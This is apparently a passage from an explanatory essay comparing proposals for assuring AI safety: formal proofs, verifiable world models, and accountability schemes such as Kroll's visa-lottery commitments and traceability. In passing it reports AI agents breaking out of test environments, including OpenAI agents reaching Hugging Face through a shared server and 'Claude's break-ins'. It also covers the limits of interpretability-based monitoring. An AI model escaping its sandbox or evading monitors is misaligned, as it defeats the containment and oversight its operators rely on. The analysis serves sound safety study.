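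Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system would need one to carry out a complicated plan to seize power. Even if such models are possible, people might not be able to understand or check them. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or clarity.

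Instead of predicting what people will do, the verifier could require the system to be safe for every action a person might take, within some range. If the range included any pedestrian jumping in front of a self-driving car, the car could hardly drive. With a narrower range, the car could drive, but the proof would not cover a pedestrian who did something outside it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want software to watch for signs that the world model is wrong and switch to a simpler backup system, for example one that stops the car safely.

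### A proof about code and a model's weights

Someone could prove that a language model's program does its arithmetic correctly, but the proof would apply equally to a helpful model and a malicious one, because they differ in their weights, which no programmer chose.

Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this problem and expect that most powerful systems in use would not be neural networks. Developers would train a network to discover a good method, then extract the method and rewrite it as ordinary code that they could verify. They argue that networks are valuable because they learn well, and that ordinary code could run the finished method just as efficiently.

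To extract the method, researchers would have to understand how the network works. Mechanistic interpretability aims to provide this understanding by breaking a network into parts with understandable roles. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro were impressed by its progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. A complete account had proved difficult to produce. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

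Two leading teams have moved away from the research that Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on, while models have kept growing more capable. These decisions do not show that a full explanation is impossible. Lindsey also gives practical reasons for the change, including the need to investigate incidents such as Claude's break-ins.

Partial explanations are proving more useful. Anthropic's monitoring uses tools that translate some of a model's internal activity into text, although Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Such explanations are also becoming more necessary, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and investigators may therefore learn less from its transcripts.

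Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking individual outputs, which avoids the need to understand the weights. This works well if the output is code with a clear specification. If the output is advice or an email, the verifier again needs a definition of harm and a model of the reader.

### Accountability without a proof of safety

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, examine computer systems that make decisions about people, such as who gets a visa or a tax audit. They argue that publishing the source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. They were responding to the many legal scholars who wanted operators to publish more about these systems.

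Publishing a system's code is not sufficient because even experts struggle to predict what a program will do by reading it. If the system learned its rule from data, the code shows only how it learned. People also cannot tell from published code whether the operator used it in their case. Publication can also do harm, for instance by teaching tax cheats how to avoid an audit.

Revealing a rule is often unnecessary because an operator can prove that it followed the rule without doing so. Kroll and colleagues want operators to demonstrate "procedural regularity", which means announcing a set of rules and applying them consistently. They show how the US government could do this for its immigrant visa lottery.

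In a simplified version of such a lottery, the agency might publish a hash of its program and of a long secret number before the draw. Officials then roll dice in public, and the program combines the result with the secret number to choose the winners. The hash prevents the agency from changing its secret number after seeing the dice, and applicants cannot predict the draw. Afterwards, a zero-knowledge proof shows each applicant that their result came from the program the agency had committed to.

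Kroll and colleagues therefore also rely on proofs, but their proofs have to establish much less. Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes later used software to analyse several accountability schemes, including the one by Kroll and colleagues, in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018). They count a scheme as accountable if it can identify everyone who broke its rules and thereby caused a security violation.

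Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can apply a bad rule with perfect consistency. They also describe methods for reducing discrimination, but Kim (2017) replies in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone cannot prevent it, because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* adds that such methods are essential but cannot replace transparency laws, which also give the public a say in how governments use these systems.

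Kroll's later paper, *Outlining Traceability* (2021), asks for more than consistent rules. It argues that people need to know how a system worked, and how and for what purpose its makers created it, so that they can explain its behavior. Some engineering standards have a similar aim. Azarang quotes one definition of traceability under which each part of a software product should establish "its reason for existing".

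### What each side would accept

| Source | What would be enough | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro | A proof that the system meets a specification written by people, on hardware that runs nothing unproved | The specification omits a serious harm |
| Dalrymple and colleagues | A low enough limit on the probability of harm, based on a world model that outsiders can inspect | The world model is wrong |
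| Kroll and colleagues | Evidence that the operator applied its announced rules in every case, so that courts and the public can hold it to them | The rules are bad and nobody changes them |
| *Outlining Traceability* | Records that connect the system's behaviour to its design and purpose | Nobody uses the records in time |

Much of the disagreement comes from the harms each group has in mind. A court can order an agency to rerun an unfair visa lottery, but Tegmark and Omohundro are worried about human extinction, which could not be reversed. A strict requirement for proof makes more sense for that kind of harm, if anyone can write an adequate specification.

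OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face falls between the two. A fairly modest proof, that no test computer could send data to the internet, might have prevented it. That proof would not have required defining harm or understanding the agents' weights. But if it had covered only the agents' own virtual computers, it would have missed the shared server they got out through. For a useful proof, OpenAI's staff would have needed an accurate record of every machine the agents could reach, and they would have had to redo the proof whenever someone changed the network.
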